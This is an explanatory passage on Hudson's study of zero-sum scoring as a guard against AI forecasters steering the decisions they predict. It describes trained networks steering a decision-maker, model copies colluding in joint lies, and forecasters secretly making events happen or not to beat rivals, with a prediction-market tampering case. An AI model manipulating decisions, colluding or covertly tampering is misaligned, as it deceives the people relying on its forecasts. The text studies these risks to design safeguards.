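Hudson tested whether competition stops forecasters from steering decisions, using small neural networks in a simulated problem with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The decision-maker favored actions with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately made steering easy to learn by including each forecast's effect on the decision in the training calculation.

With an ordinary accuracy reward, the networks became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered it toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

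In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer, and compared zero-sum training with training in which forecasts couldn't affect the decision. Scoring a network against an identical copy worked about as well as removing its influence, which makes sense because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Scoring it against a slightly different version, made by randomly switching off parts of it, reduced steering faster and further.

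These experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions nearly hold. The forecasters had almost the same information, and the decision rule was known and simple. The experiments are weak evidence about language models that use different sources to forecast real events.

### Unequal information and collusion

If one forecaster knows more than the other, the incentive to steer can return. Suppose the rival knows nothing and says 50% for both projects, and the company averages the two forecasts. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, the company funds A and the forecaster's expected margin over its rival is zero. If it instead says 9% for A and 10% for B, the company funds B and the expected margin rises to 0.16, the same amount it would gain by steering under an absolute Brier score.

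An ordinary market doesn't stop forecasters from influencing what they predict. A commenter on Hudson's post about the work, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, points out that a market can be zero-sum overall without being zero-sum among the traders who share a particular piece of knowledge. If only one trader has that knowledge, that trader can still profit by steering the outcome.

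Hudson suggests using copies of one model, which have the same information, but similar forecasters add less information to a crowd and share mistakes. If both copies wrongly believe that A has a 5% chance, the company funds B and nobody discovers the error. Hudson also hopes that similarly capable models would have beliefs close enough that steering would hardly be worthwhile, but doubts this would be true of very powerful models. In the post, Hudson is skeptical that any score can guarantee honesty when forecasters have private information.

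Collusion is a limited problem when forecasters care only about their scores. Two forecasters' margins always add up to zero, so they can't both gain by lying together. In a larger group, colluders can gain only if the others lose, and an honest forecaster with the same information never expects to lose.

However, colluders who want B funded for some other reason also lose nothing by lying together. Each could gain 0.20 by telling the truth while the other lies, but a copy might expect the other to make the same choice and so see no opportunity to gain. Hudson's argument requires each copy to treat the other's report as fixed, and the post describes ensuring this as an open problem. During training, the developer can update one copy while holding the other fixed, as Hudson did, which rewards the updated copy for abandoning a joint lie. That doesn't guarantee the model will treat the other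 copy's report as fixed after training.

### Forecasters who can act

Hudson's result also assumes that forecasters influence events only through their forecasts. Suppose everyone correctly gives an event a 90% chance, but one forecaster can secretly decide whether it happens.

| Secret action and report | Improvement in own Brier score | Gain in margin over rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the event happen and reports 100% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
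| Prevents the event and reports 0% | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The absolute score is the same for both actions, so the forecaster would probably choose the easier one. The difference score is 81 times as high for the surprise, because the surprise makes the rivals badly wrong, so competition makes this kind of manipulation more attractive.

Bettors have the same incentive. Someone who can force a "yes" when contracts cost 10 cents can turn $100 into $1,000. In April 2026, French police were investigating possible tampering with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport (Michigan Public, 2026). An unusual temperature spike had earned a Polymarket trader thousands of dollars. The French weather service said it had filed a complaint, and the trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause (NPR, 2026). This doesn't prove that the trader tampered with the sensor.

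Manipulating an outcome is different from manipulating a market's price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites laboratory markets in which other traders discounted manipulators' orders, so prices stayed as accurate as before. But traders can't correct a false sensor reading once a contract has settled on it. The paper also models traders who move the asset price that settles a contract. In its model, they take money from ordinary traders and make the asset's price less informative. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who can both bet on a vote and influence it.

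Hudson replies that a predictive model, by default, can only make predictions. This answer is good for a model that only returns a probability, but weaker for an agent that can also send messages or spend money. Equal information would help here too, since rivals who knew that a forecaster planned to tamper with a sensor would change their own forecasts, but that forecaster has a strong reason to keep the plan secret.

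An organizer could instead design the payments so that they never reward harmful actions. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, show that in the worst case, the cost of doing this, relative to a scheme without this protection, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. It may be cheaper to make outcomes harder to manipulate, for instance by settling a temperature contract on the median of three weather stations, so that tampering with one sensor has much less effect.
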